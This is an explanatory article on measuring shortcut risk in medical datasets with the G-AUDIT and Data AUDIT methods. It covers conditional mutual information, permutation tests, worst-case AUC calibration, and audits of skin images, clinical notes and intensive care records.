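Pavlak and colleagues nevertheless describe direct prediction of the attribute as a strong upper bound on detectability. The two descriptions are compatible if theirs refers to what a diagnostic model would detect. The surrogate is trained only to predict the clinic, while a diagnostic model learns about the clinic only as far as it helps with the diagnosis. But the bound is not strict, because a large diagnostic model could detect a cue that a small surrogate misses.

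### Why the diagnosis has to be held fixed

Suppose the photographs contain no trace of the clinic and the surrogate has only learned to recognise cancer, as in the problem described earlier. If it predicts clinic 1 for every malignant lesion and clinic 2 for every benign one, it will be right for 300 + 450 photographs, or 75% of them.

The model's guess at the attribute would be the diagnosis under another name, so MI(A;Â), the false detectability, would equal the utility, MI(A;Y), which is 0.214 bits. Any attribute with high utility could then look detectable too, and an auditor would mistake one piece of evidence for two.

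The solution is to measure the information within each diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues use the conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

The first term is the uncertainty about the surrogate's guess once the diagnosis is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the true clinic is also known. This surrogate always guesses clinic 1 for malignant lesions and clinic 2 for benign ones. The diagnosis determines its guess, so both terms are zero, and so is the detectability.

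Holding the diagnosis fixed would not be worthwhile if it also removed genuine traces. Suppose instead that the clinics use different cameras, and that a surrogate correctly identifies the camera in 90% of photographs from each clinic, whatever the diagnosis.

| | No trace of the clinic | Visible trace of the clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of the surrogate's guesses | Diagnosis | Camera |
| Correct guesses | 75% | 90% |
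| MI(A;Â) | 0.214 bits | 0.531 bits |
| CMI(Â;A\|Y) | 0 bits | 0.398 bits |

The score for the visible trace falls from 0.531 to 0.398 bits, but the maximum possible score also falls, because the diagnosis alone provides some information about the clinic and leaves only 0.786 bits of uncertainty. The surrogate recovers about half of the available information in both calculations.

### Separate surrogates in G-AUDIT

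When the disease shapes the data, Drenkow and colleagues use the separate surrogates for malignant and benign lesions described earlier, pool all the predictions and compute the ordinary MI(A;Â). This only partly solves the problem, because each surrogate can still predict the more common clinic in its group. In the example with no trace, these predictions would again be right for 750 photographs and the pooled score would again be 0.214 bits, although their conditional mutual information would be zero.

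Separate surrogates also have less training data. With three folds, the surrogate for malignant lesions would train on about 233 photographs, compared with about 667 for a surrogate trained on all lesions, so it might miss a faint trace that the larger set would reveal. When the disease shapes the image, one surrogate trained on all the data and scored with conditional mutual information looks like the better design for a new version of the tool.

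Neither design works when the attribute and the label match perfectly. In the COVID-19 datasets described earlier, each diagnosis had only one source, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if the source is obvious in every image. Separate surrogates could each learn only one answer, so their pooled score would be perfect even if the source were invisible. No calculation on such a dataset can separate the source from the disease. An attribute with utility close to the maximum therefore deserves attention whatever its detectability, and the auditor needs other images in which the attribute and the label don't always match.

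A milder version of this problem appeared in Pavlak and colleagues' experiments, where detectability fell as utility rose. They concluded that the two scores are not independent.

### Telling a small score from zero

Even after adjustment, a score calculated from a limited number of photographs is rarely exactly zero. Pavlak and colleagues used a permutation test to judge whether a small score could be due to chance. Their version, based on work by Jakob Runge, swaps attribute values between closely matching samples.

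For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this amounts to shuffling the clinic names among the 350 malignant photographs and, separately, among the 650 benign ones. Clinic 1 still has 300 malignant and 200 benign lesions after the shuffle, so the link between clinic and diagnosis is unchanged. But the names are no longer tied to particular photographs, so any match between the names and the surrogate's guesses beyond what the diagnosis explains is accidental. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large accidental scores tend to be. If the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor treats the attribute as detectable.

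For G-AUDIT, Drenkow and colleagues report confidence intervals from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the samples at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. If two attributes have similar scores and their intervals overlap, their order may not be reliable. If the auditor redraws only the finished predictions, the interval may be too narrow because it leaves out the variation that would come from retraining the surrogates.

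### Two tests with a known answer

An auditor of real data doesn't know in advance which attributes are visible, so Pavlak and colleagues used the HAM10000 skin images to check their method on attributes they had made up.

The first was the "invisible artifact", a random tag attached to unchanged images. The team varied how strongly the tag was linked to the diagnosis. When the link was reasonably strong, the networks' AUC was well above 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval for the conditional mutual information included zero at every strength. The team also compared each score with those from 1,000 shuffled samples.

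A method that always returned "invisible" would pass that test too, so the second experiment used a mark that was actually present. The team added Gaussian noise, which is random changes to the pixel values, and weakened it in steps. The noise had no link to the diagnosis, so a surrogate could not detect it by recognising cancer, and the ordinary AUC was therefore a fair measure of whether it was visible. Sigma, the strength of the noise, is the standard deviation of the changes. The last column gives the share of shuffled scores that the real score exceeded.

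| Sigma | AUC | Adjusted CMI | Percentile in permutation test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0496 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | −0.0004 | 8.9% |
| 0 (no noise) | 0.52 | −0.00005 | 59.5% |

At a sigma of 0.05 or higher, the surrogate separated noisy from clean images perfectly and the conditional score stayed at almost 1. At 0.001, none of the three measures detected the noise. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, a sigma of 0.01 would typically change a pixel by only two or three of its 256 brightness levels.

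The result at 0.01 is the most useful for someone reading an audit because it shows that an attribute with a low detectability score can still be detected. The AUC of 0.71 shows that the network could detect the noise fairly often, yet the adjusted score was only 0.05. For an attribute that splits the images evenly, a score of 0.05 corresponds to being right about 63% of the time. The permutation test, not the size of the score, showed that the detected signal was real.

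Neither experiment covers the case that matters most, in which a mark is both visible and linked to the diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues tested this case with 36 combinations of artificial marks and strengths of association. The permutation test correctly identified the mark as visible in 32 of them. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which had a negligible effect on the diagnostic models.

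This is good evidence for the 2023 method, but it comes from only one collection of skin images. Artificial marks are simpler than most natural ones, and noise spread over a whole image may be easier to find than a small label in a corner. The results also may not hold for G-AUDIT, because its pooled score for separate surrogates is calculated differently. An auditor could repeat the invisible-artifact test on any new dataset with little extra work, by adding a random column with a known link to the label and checking that its detectability is near zero.

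### Reading the plot

G-AUDIT presents its results as a scatter plot with one point per attribute, with utility on one axis and detectability on the other. The table gives a hypothetical attribute for each corner of the plot.

| Utility | Detectability | Example | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | A ruler that appears mainly beside cancers | A possible shortcut, to investigate first |
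| High | Low | A clinic with many cancers but the same equipment as the others | A link that a model would struggle to use from the image |
| Low | High | Two cameras with different colours but equal cancer rates | A visible difference that does not help predict this label |
| Low | Low | The day of the week of the visit | The lowest priority |

The two mixed corners are not entirely safe. High utility with low detectability may reflect a weak surrogate. Low detectability also offers no protection if the developers later give the model the attribute directly, for instance by adding the clinic's name to the inputs. An attribute with low utility and high detectability can become a problem if the dataset changes. If a new batch of melanomas all came from one of the two cameras, the camera's utility would rise sharply, and models could already recognise it. The auditor would have to recompute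 the scores after adding the batch.

Drenkow and colleagues advise against relying on fixed thresholds for high and low scores, because the sizes of the scores are hard to compare between datasets. They look instead at how attributes rank within one dataset. This ranking is partly a matter of judgement, because the preprint gives no formula for combining the two scores. If one attribute has higher utility and another has higher detectability, the plot does not show which to check first. Pavlak and colleagues found that utility was a useful initial guide to how much a model's performance would suffer, and that detectability helped to separate attributes with similar utility.

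### Why a high score is only a hypothesis

A model could use an attribute with high utility and high detectability as a shortcut, but it won't necessarily do so. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis on its own, without accounting for the signs of disease already in the image. If the melanomas in a dataset were unmistakable, a model might gain almost nothing from the ruler.

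Any single detector can also raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* compared 12 ways of finding shortcuts in the internal representations of medical-image models. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 reported one anyway, while a rule requiring at least seven to agree gave no false positives. That rule is less sensitive, however, and would miss the weakest shortcut tested, which only five methods detected. These methods examine representations rather than raw datasets, so their error rates don't apply to G-AUDIT, but their false alarms are a reason to seek a second kind of evidence before changing a dataset.

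A high-scoring attribute may be legitimate. Suppose an audit includes whether a lesion is more than 6 millimetres across and whether there is a ruler in the photograph. If both were equally easy to see and occurred with cancer in the same proportions, they would have the same scores. A dermatologist would recognise the size as a warning sign of melanoma and the ruler as a habit of the clinic. But size could also mislead a model if one clinic photographed only its largest lesions, so the dermatologist also needs to know how each clinic chose what to photograph.

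## Estimating the worst-case loss of accuracy

An optional calibration step converts utility into a possible loss of AUC. For this step, Drenkow and colleagues measured the AUC loss with an artificial mark. The highest utility in the skin audit was only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but it corresponds to a measured AUC loss of about 0.2.

### Why there is no danger threshold

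A utility of 0.05 can be serious in one dataset and harmless in another, because utility does not measure how hard the disease is to see. If the signs are faint, even a weak clue can change how a model ranks many lesions.

Tools that test trained models have the same difficulty. *SHORTKIT-ML* treats an attribute as high-risk if a simple classifier can read it from a model's representations with 70% accuracy, but its developers say this cut-off may need to be adjusted for each medical field.

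### The calibration procedure

1. Choose a marker that a model can't miss, such as a watermark at a fixed place in an image, an extra token in a text or an extra column in a table.
2. Set the marker equal to the label in every case, then flip it in randomly chosen cases to weaken the link.
3. Train a task model, meaning one that predicts the diagnosis, on the marked data.
4. Test it on held-out cases in which the marker follows the label as often as it did in training.
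5. Test it again on a worst-case test set, in which every benign case has the marker and no malignant case does.
6. Subtract the second AUC from the first to get the loss.
7. Repeat with different numbers of flips, plot the loss against utility, and read the curve at each real attribute's utility.

The number of flips has to stay below half the cases, because flipping exactly half would make the marker useless and flipping more would make it informative again in the opposite direction. The preprint's formal description mentions inserting the marker only in the flipped cases, which would leave it unrelated to the label. Presumably the team inserted it wherever its value was 1.

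The same curve applies to every attribute in the dataset, but producing it takes far more computing than calculating utility. Testing ten strengths with three folds each would require training 30 task models. The result also depends on the choice of task model. Drenkow and colleagues used a Swin Transformer for the skin images and a transformer built for tables for the intensive care records. They report no calibration for the clinical notes.

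### How a utility of 0.05 can cost 0.2

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, half of them malignant, the marker starts on all 500 malignant images and no benign ones. Flipping it in 370 cases, 185 from each class, leaves it on 315 malignant images and 185 benign ones, so it agrees with the label in 63% of cases. Knowing the marker then reduces the label's entropy from 1 bit to 0.951 bits, which gives a utility of about 0.05.

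| Cases flipped | Agreement with the label | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 150 | 85% | 0.39 |
| 250 | 75% | 0.19 |
| 370 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 50% | 0 |

Utility falls much faster than agreement, so a utility score of 0.05 is less trivial than it looks. Still, a rule that used only this marker would have an AUC of 0.63, just 0.13 better than guessing. A loss of 0.2 is possible because the worst-case test set does more than remove the marker.

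With the link intact, in random pairs of one malignant and one benign image, the marker is on only the malignant image 40% of the time and on only the benign image 14% of the time. In the remaining pairs it is on both or neither, so it can't affect their order. In the worst-case set, the marker is on only the benign image in every pair, so a marker that was right 63% of the time in training is now always wrong.

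An idealised model shows how much this matters. In it, the classifier's scores for malignant and benign images form two bell curves of equal width, its AUC on unmarked images is 0.825, and it gives the marker the best possible weight for 63% agreement. A starting AUC of 0.825 happens to reproduce the published loss of about 0.2.

| Marker in the test images | AUC | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the label in 63% of cases, as in training | 0.843 | none |
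| Absent from every image | 0.825 | 0.02 |
| Agrees in 50%, so the link is gone | 0.807 | 0.04 |
| Agrees in 37%, the mirror image of training | 0.767 | 0.08 |
| Agrees in none, the worst-case set | 0.642 | 0.20 |

Most of the loss occurs because the reversal is complete, but the loss also depends heavily on the task. If the signs of disease were clear enough for an AUC of 0.95 on unmarked images, the same marker would lower the AUC by only about 0.05 in the worst-case set.

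### The evidence from Data AUDIT

Pavlak and colleagues tested the underlying idea in 2023 on the HAM10000 skin images. In their experiment with JPEG compression, only the benign images in the worst-case test set had the compression. As the compression's utility in training rose, the models' AUC on this set fell rapidly to below 0.5.

A model that had only lost a useful clue would do no worse than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. These models scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked benign lesions above malignant ones more often than not, so they must have been relying on the compression.

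For each of its 36 combinations of artificial mark and strength of association, the team also compared the AUC on the worst-case set with the AUC on a test set that kept the association found in the training data. The loss in AUC grew with utility. In the four combinations that the permutation test missed, the AUC changed by an average of only 0.0003.

The team compared marks of equal utility to see whether detectability also mattered. At each of five levels of utility, the more detectable marks tended to cause larger losses. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, ranged from 0.716 to 0.800. Without ties, this would mean that the more detectable of two marks also caused the larger loss in 86% to 90% of pairs.

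Other researchers have also linked the strength of a shortcut to its harm. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), accuracy in the worst-performing group rose as the training data included more cases that broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

The shape of the curve can vary a lot. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, with the thickness of the writing acting as a shortcut. Methods for suppressing the shortcut brought no substantial gain until the agreement exceeded 85%, which suggests that weaker links did little harm. But on the skin images, a link equivalent to 63% agreement was enough for a loss of about 0.2. The idealised model would predict this difference, because digits are much easier to classify than skin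 lesions.

### Is it really an upper bound?

Drenkow and colleagues call their estimate an approximate upper bound on the risk. They reason that a real attribute is no easier to detect than the marker, and that no change in the link could be worse than a complete reversal. This argument is sensible for a single attribute and a fixed model, and the true loss will often be much smaller than the bound.

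One reason is that the curve does not account for the real attribute's detectability. Two attributes with the same utility get the same potential loss, even if one is obvious in every image and the other is almost invisible. For the intensive care data, Drenkow and colleagues put the worst-case loss for some attributes as high as 0.2 "assuming full detectability".

Complete reversals must also be rare in practice. Müller and Berens measured the difference between removing a link and reversing it. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays in which the diagnosis matched the patient's sex in 95% of cases. The AUC was 0.79 on test images with no link between the two, and 0.46 when 95% of the test images had the opposite link. For eye scans where the shortcut was an artificial filter, the figures were 0.92 and 0.74. The training link in both experiments (a utility of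 about 0.71) was far stronger than any in the skin audit, so the sizes of these losses don't apply there, but reversing a link probably still lowers performance more than removing it.

The loss can also exceed the estimate, most obviously if the developers later use a different kind of model. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) stamped chest X-rays with symbols that matched the findings. They trained one network on the diagnostic labels and another of the same design to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, then trained both a little further on unmarked images.

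| Symbols on the test images | Network trained on labels | Network trained on reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Matching the findings | 0.992 | 0.897 |
| Reversed | 0.012 | 0.648 |

The two networks were almost equally good on unmarked X-rays, but reversing the symbols lowered one network's score by 0.98 and the other's by 0.25. Calibrating with the second network would have badly underestimated the risk to the first. Palepu and Beam note that the link between their symbols and the diagnosis was probably stronger than would be found in a typical dataset. Even so, developers should calibrate with the kind of model they intend to use.

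The choice of marker may matter too. A watermark occupies one small area, whereas a difference between cameras can affect the whole picture. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) found that local and diffuse shortcuts show up differently across a network's layers. A model therefore may not learn two shortcuts equally readily, even if both are fully detectable. An auditor worried about cameras could run a second calibration with a slight colour shift as the marker.

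The curve can also understate the risk from attributes with many values, such as the year or the width of an image, because the marker has only two. Suppose the year has an entropy of 3 bits, the label has 1 bit, and the auditor adjusts utility by the average of the two. A score of 0.05 for the year then means about 0.1 bits of information about the diagnosis, twice what the marker provides at the same score. A marker would need to agree with the label in 68% of cases to provide as much.

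The calibration also treats one shortcut at a time. Adding up the estimates would be wrong for attributes such as image width, image height and year, which may all be proxies for the same clinic. But separate shortcuts can fail together. In the idealised model, if two independent markers each agreed with the label in 63% of cases and both reversed, the loss would be about 0.44, more than twice the loss from one. Boland and colleagues trained networks on data with several artificial shortcuts at once to test a way of suppressing them, and an auditor could extend the calibration by training on similar data.

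Finally, the curve has a margin of error. The confidence intervals for the skin images come from only three folds, and a 95% interval from three values extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average. Drenkow and colleagues describe the estimated losses in their introduction as often above 0.2, but their results give about 0.2 for the skin images and at most 0.2 for the intensive care data. It seems safest to read the figure as roughly 0.2.

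### What a hospital can learn from the estimate

A loss of 0.2 would matter a lot in a clinic. *Faster but Not Truer* offers a comparison with the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals use to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospitalizations found an AUC of 0.63, while the vendor had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The gap gives a sense of scale, though nobody has shown that a shortcut caused it. An attribute with a potential loss that large deserves investigation before one with a potential loss near zero, which can probably wait.

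A hospital can't use the estimate to predict a model's accuracy, because that depends on how heavily the finished model relies on the attribute and how the attribute relates to the disease among the hospital's own patients. If the attribute and the disease are linked in the same way there as in the training data, relying on the attribute may even improve accuracy. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) describes a model that tended to give higher scores to scans from one collection, which also contained more cancers. Raising that collection's share of the test set inflated the AUC, although the model had not changed.

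For the smartphone photographs that ICT&health describes, the ruler and the clinic's camera are missing rather than reversed. The idealised model would lose only about 0.02 of AUC if its marker disappeared. However, AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a clinic usually has to choose a score above which it refers a patient for further tests.

If the clinic set that cut-off to catch 90% of cancers while the marker appeared as it did in training, the same model would catch only about 81% once the marker disappeared. Every image would then get the lower score that goes with having no marker, so the number of missed cancers would nearly double even though the ranking barely suffered. False alarms would also fall, from about 44% of benign lesions to 33%.

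An auditor can get more relevant figures without further training by testing the models the calibration has already produced on images with no marker, or with a link as strong as the one in the hospital's own records. The auditor should also report the share of cancers missed at the intended cut-off, since the loss of AUC may not reflect it.

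## What audits of skin, hospital-record and intensive-care data found

Drenkow and colleagues audited an image dataset, a text dataset and a tabular dataset. In each, the attributes that looked most worrying were mainly ones an ordinary fairness review would skip, such as the width of an image file or a missing temperature reading. The March and June 2025 versions of the preprint give the same figures for all three audits. In August 2026, after the journal had published the study, the Jerusalem Post named the same top-ranked attributes for the images and clinical notes, but it printed no scores and left out the intensive care data.

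### Skin images

The skin audit used the ISIC 2019 collection, with malignant or benign as the label. The table gives results for all seven attributes. The two F1 columns show how accurately a model identified each attribute, one for G-AUDIT's surrogate networks and the other for a diagnostic model examined with SPLIT, an older test.

| Attribute | Detectability | Utility | Surrogate F1 | SPLIT F1 |
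| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image height | 0.887 | 0.050 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.865 | 0.048 | 0.510 | 0.583 |
| Year | 0.862 | 0.052 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
| Skin colour | 0.424 | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.632 |
| Place on the body | 0.169 | 0.012 | 0.288 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.168 | 0.003 | 0.736 | 0.768 |
| Age | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 0.334 |

Year, height and width rank well above the other attributes. Their utilities are too close for their order to mean much, and each is about twice as detectable as skin colour, which ranks fourth.

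The likely explanation is that ISIC 2019 combines several datasets, including HAM10000 and BCN20000, which different institutions compiled using different cameras and patient populations. If one collection has a larger share of cancers, anything that distinguishes its images from the others will help predict cancer, just as the hospital did in the chest X-ray study. Year, height and width would then all be indicators of which collection an image came from.

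The audit can't confirm this, because the source of each image was not among its attributes. An auditor could check by recording which collection each image came from and recomputing the utility of width within each collection. If the utility fell to almost zero, the mixing of collections would be the cause.

Age has the fourth-highest utility, as a dermatologist would expect, since skin cancer becomes more common with age. The low detectability of age may understate what a diagnostic model could use, because the adjusted score is relative to the attribute's entropy, the total amount of information in it. If the age bins had an entropy of 3.5 bits, a score of 0.112 would mean that the surrogates recovered about 0.4 bits. Sex has a higher score, 0.168, but that means at most 0.17 bits, because the entropy of sex is at most 1 bit. Telling old skin from young could help with a diagnosis even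 if the network could never tell a patient of 62 from one of 67.

Skin colour, recorded on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, is fairly easy to detect in the images. But its utility is 0.000, so the share of malignant lesions must have been practically the same for every skin type. Knowing the skin type alone would not help a model predict the diagnosis, so training would not encourage the model to use it as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate on dark skin, for instance because it had few examples to learn from.

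The preprint's description of ISIC 2019 also mentions race, but neither its results nor its list of audited attributes includes it.

### Why F1 and detectability disagree

The surrogates' F1 score for width is only 0.510, although width is one of the most detectable attributes. Sex has a respectable F1 score but low detectability. Both mismatches can arise from how the scores work.

F1 measures a model's accuracy on a category by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of the images the model puts in the category that belong there, and recall is the share of the category's images that the model finds. Drenkow and colleagues report the macro-average, the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a category with 20 images counts as much as one with 10,000.

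Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images in four width bins, two common ones with 4,900 images each and two rare ones with 100 each. A surrogate classifies every common-width image correctly, but it labels all images of one rare width as the first common width and all images of the other as the second. It is right for 98% of the images. Its F1 is 0.99 for each common width and 0 for each rare one, so the macro-average is about 0.5. The detectability, which is calculated over all the images, is between 0.88 and 1, depending on which entropy the auditor uses as the maximum.

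These made-up figures are close to the real ones for width. An F1 of 0.510 could come from a network that almost always recognises the width, but other explanations are possible because the preprint does not give the number of images in each bin.

For sex, the F1 and detectability scores may describe the same performance. If the data contained equal numbers of men and women and the surrogate was equally accurate for both, an F1 of 0.736 would mean it was right 73.6% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to 0.167 bits of information out of a possible 1, and the published detectability is 0.168. The F1 looks better because random guessing already scores 0.5. For age, random guessing among 18 bins would score less than 0.06, so the surrogates' 0.292 is further above chance than it looks.

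The auditor should therefore rank attributes by detectability and use F1 to check individual results. Ranking them by F1 would put sex third and width fifth.

### Checking the skin results with SPLIT

SPLIT examines a diagnostic model after training. The tester replaces the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation of an image into a diagnosis. The tester then trains only the new layer to predict an attribute, such as the year, and tests it on held-out images. If it predicts the attribute better than chance, the representation contains information about that attribute. Drenkow and colleagues took the method from earlier studies of whether medical-image models encode characteristics such as a patient's race.

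On the skin images, a Swin Transformer trained to diagnose cancer retained enough information for one new layer to identify the year almost perfectly. For six of the seven attributes, the SPLIT score was within 0.1 of the surrogates' F1. This agreement supports G-AUDIT because the surrogates were smaller networks of a different kind.

The exception is body site, for which SPLIT reached an F1 of 0.624 and the surrogates reached 0.288. The images evidently contain more information about body site than the surrogates captured, so the detectability of 0.169 is probably too low. The surrogates may have been too small, or may each have had too few training images if the team trained them separately on malignant and benign lesions. Even with a better surrogate, body site would not be a leading concern, because its utility is only 0.012.

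The two methods agree less well when SPLIT is compared with detectability itself. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the seven skin attributes, the correlation with SPLIT is 0.46 for detectability and 0.89 for the surrogates' F1. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different scores. Both correlations are rough because there are only seven attributes.

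SPLIT can't show whether the diagnostic model uses an attribute in its diagnoses. All the image networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and such networks may encode sharpness or colour whether or not these affect the diagnosis. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a good SPLIT score doesn't prove that a dataset is biased, since information about an attribute may be relevant to the task.

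### Where the rulers were measured

Rulers do not appear in the ISIC table because the audit had no record of them. The evidence on rulers comes from the 2023 audit of HAM10000, in which Pavlak and colleagues ranked four attributes in this order of concern:

1. data source
2. skin type
3. presence of a ruler
4. presence of gentian violet markings

The networks could detect all four from the images, even after the team controlled for the diagnosis. The data source was easier to detect than the other three and more informative about malignancy. Pavlak and colleagues believed they were the first to document the data source as a potential shortcut. They cite independent work that also found detectable differences between the sources.

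In the one audit that scored both, where an image came from was a greater concern than whether it contained a ruler. A plausible reason is that a difference between cameras can affect every image from a clinic, while a ruler appears in only some of them. ICT&health and The Jerusalem Post both used rulers to explain G-AUDIT, and they are a good illustration, but they were not its main result on skin images.

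The two skin audits had similar results, but they are not independent. HAM10000 is part of ISIC 2019 and has 10,015 images, about 40% as many as the larger collection's training set. A difference between sources in one dataset would probably also appear in the other.

The results for skin type are harder to reconcile. It ranked second of four attributes in HAM10000 but had no utility in ISIC 2019. The extra images in ISIC 2019 may have weakened or cancelled the link between skin type and malignancy, or the skin types in the two datasets may have come from different records. The link may also have been weak in both datasets, since an attribute can rank second of four with a very small score. A hospital that trained a model on HAM10000 alone could not use the ISIC 2019 result to rule out skin type as a source of bias.

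### Stigmatizing language in clinical notes

The second audit used 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins Medicine records, each labelled by whether it stigmatized the patient. Drenkow and colleagues trained BERT models to predict this label and three attributes: the patient's race, sex and clinical specialty (internal medicine, surgery, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, or paediatrics).

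| Task | Some of the keywords | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility and obstinacy | claims, insists, adamant | All three utilities were low, but sex was unusually detectable |
| Compliance | refused, declined, adherent | Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex |
| Appearance and demeanour | combative, unkempt, pleasant | Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex |

Researchers can use such models to estimate how often clinicians write about patients in this way. They have good reason to expect the rate to differ between groups, since Black patients are more likely than white patients to experience discrimination. But a model that relied on race would distort the estimate. If it had learned to associate stigmatizing language with notes about Black patients, it would tend to flag more of it there, even in a hospital whose doctors wrote about everyone the same way.

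The results suggest that specialty is the more likely shortcut for two of the tasks. The preprint does not explain why, but one possible reason is that the same keyword can have different meanings in different departments. In obstetrics, "declined" might usually record a patient's choice about a routine test, while in an emergency department it might more often describe a dispute. A model that identified the department would then predict the label more accurately without interpreting the sentence.

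Specialty also partly indicates a patient's race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients are female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients are Black. This may partly explain why specialty scores higher than race or sex.

Keith Harrigian and colleagues studied the same notes in 2023. They tested whether they could predict each attribute from the last internal layer of models trained on the three tasks, which is much the same idea as SPLIT. The only demographic attribute they could predict better than the baseline was sex, in the credibility task. According to Drenkow and colleagues, the compliance and appearance models probably encoded no more about race and sex than the models' reliance on specialty could explain.

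Consistent with this, G-AUDIT found that sex was more detectable in the credibility task than any other attribute in any of the three tasks. A plausible reason is that "claims" and "insists" often follow "he" or "she", whereas a phrase such as "noncompliant with medication" needs no pronoun. However, sex had little utility in this task, so a model would gain little from recognising it.

This agreement is encouraging but limited, because both studies used notes from the same hospital system, and Harrigian and Ayah Zirikly worked on both. Drenkow and colleagues also plot the scores for the notes but give no table like the one for skin images, so it is hard to tell how much higher specialty scored than the other attributes.

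### How a model can treat groups unequally without using race

Drenkow and colleagues warn that the lower utility of race does not mean a model will work equally well for Black and white patients.

Suppose the notes contain 100 stigmatizing passages from paediatrics, 95 of them about Black patients, and 400 from other departments, half of them about Black patients. A model with no information about race has learned that such language is rare in paediatrics, so it misses 50% of the passages there and 20% elsewhere.

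| | Black patients | Other patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stigmatizing passages | 295 | 205 |
| Missed in paediatrics | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Missed elsewhere | 40 | 40 |
| Share missed | 30% | 21% |

The model would understate how often clinicians stigmatize Black patients, purely because of where those patients received care. Deleting race from the data would not help. A developer would have to compare the two groups' error rates, then compare them within each specialty to find the reason.

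Outside researchers cannot repeat the Johns Hopkins audit because the notes are private. However, *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* describes an open dataset that Harrigian's team also prepared, with 5,043 sentences from the discharge summaries of 4,259 patients at a Boston hospital. The annotators judged 64.4% of the sentences stigmatizing, compared with 42.8% in an earlier estimate by other researchers who used a narrower range of terms. If each summary could be matched to a specialty, an audit of this dataset could show whether specialty outranks race and sex at another hospital too. The ranking might depend on how the label is defined, since the definition changes the proportions so much.

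### Deaths in intensive care

The third audit used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Drenkow and colleagues extracted 34,386 records to predict whether a patient would die. The data included the measurements used to calculate SAPS II, a standard score of how ill a patient is after the first 24 hours in intensive care. These measurements include age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results and the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness.

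Of the 40 yes-or-no attributes, 11 were for ethnicity and five for insurance. The rest recorded treatments and missing measurements.

Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. Some are trivial to detect because of how the table records them. For example, it marks a missing temperature with an impossible negative number. Others can probably be predicted from each other. Laboratories often measure sodium, potassium and bicarbonate from the same blood sample, so a patient who lacks one result is likely to lack the others.

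The team also found that treatments were highly detectable, including ventilation and the drugs dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin. Doctors use these drugs to raise dangerously low blood pressure, so blood pressure readings may reveal who received them. The attribute list has a column called "vaso", presumably for any drug of this kind. If that column stayed in the surrogates' input, it would have made the individual drugs easier to predict.

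It is harder to tell whether these attributes are shortcuts than it was for image width. A patient who needs norepinephrine is usually very ill, so the drug is a reasonable sign of danger. But its use also reflects a doctor's decision, and doctors elsewhere may decide differently. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of hospitals with different rules for ordering tests.

Suppose one hospital orders a bilirubin test only for the half of its patients who worry the doctors. Of those tested, 20% die, compared with 5% of the rest. A rule that predicted death only from whether a patient had a test result would have an AUC of 0.67. If a second hospital with the same kind of patients tested everyone, the rule would give them all the same score and its AUC would fall to 0.5, even if the bilirubin results were accurate in both hospitals. It would also predict a death rate of 20% when the true rate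 was 12.5%.

How the team coded ethnicity and insurance also matters. *SHORTKIT-ML* merged Asian, Black, Hispanic and other patients into one non-white group in its chest X-ray work, and its developers warn that this may hide patterns specific to one group. The intensive care audit kept 11 ethnicity columns and scored each separately. This avoids most of the merging, but no single column shows how much the whole ethnicity field reveals about a patient's risk of death. An auditor could also score the full field's utility with almost no extra work.

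### Agreement with SPLIT across six kinds of surrogate

The intensive care data allowed a larger comparison with SPLIT than the skin images did. The diagnostic model, which in this case predicted death, was an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. Drenkow and colleagues used SPLIT to rank the attributes by how well each could be recovered from this model. They then compared the ranking with the detectability scores from six kinds of surrogate.

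| Surrogate model | Rank correlation with SPLIT |
| --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.92 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.86 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 |
| XGBoost | 0.75 |

The preprint's results section describes these six models as "task models", but according to its methods section, they predicted the attributes, and only the FT-Transformer served as the task model.

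With typical data, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that two methods agree, for about 78% of attribute pairs, on which attribute is more detectable. At 0.92, they agree for about 88% of pairs. All six correlations were too high to be plausibly explained by chance (p < 0.0001).

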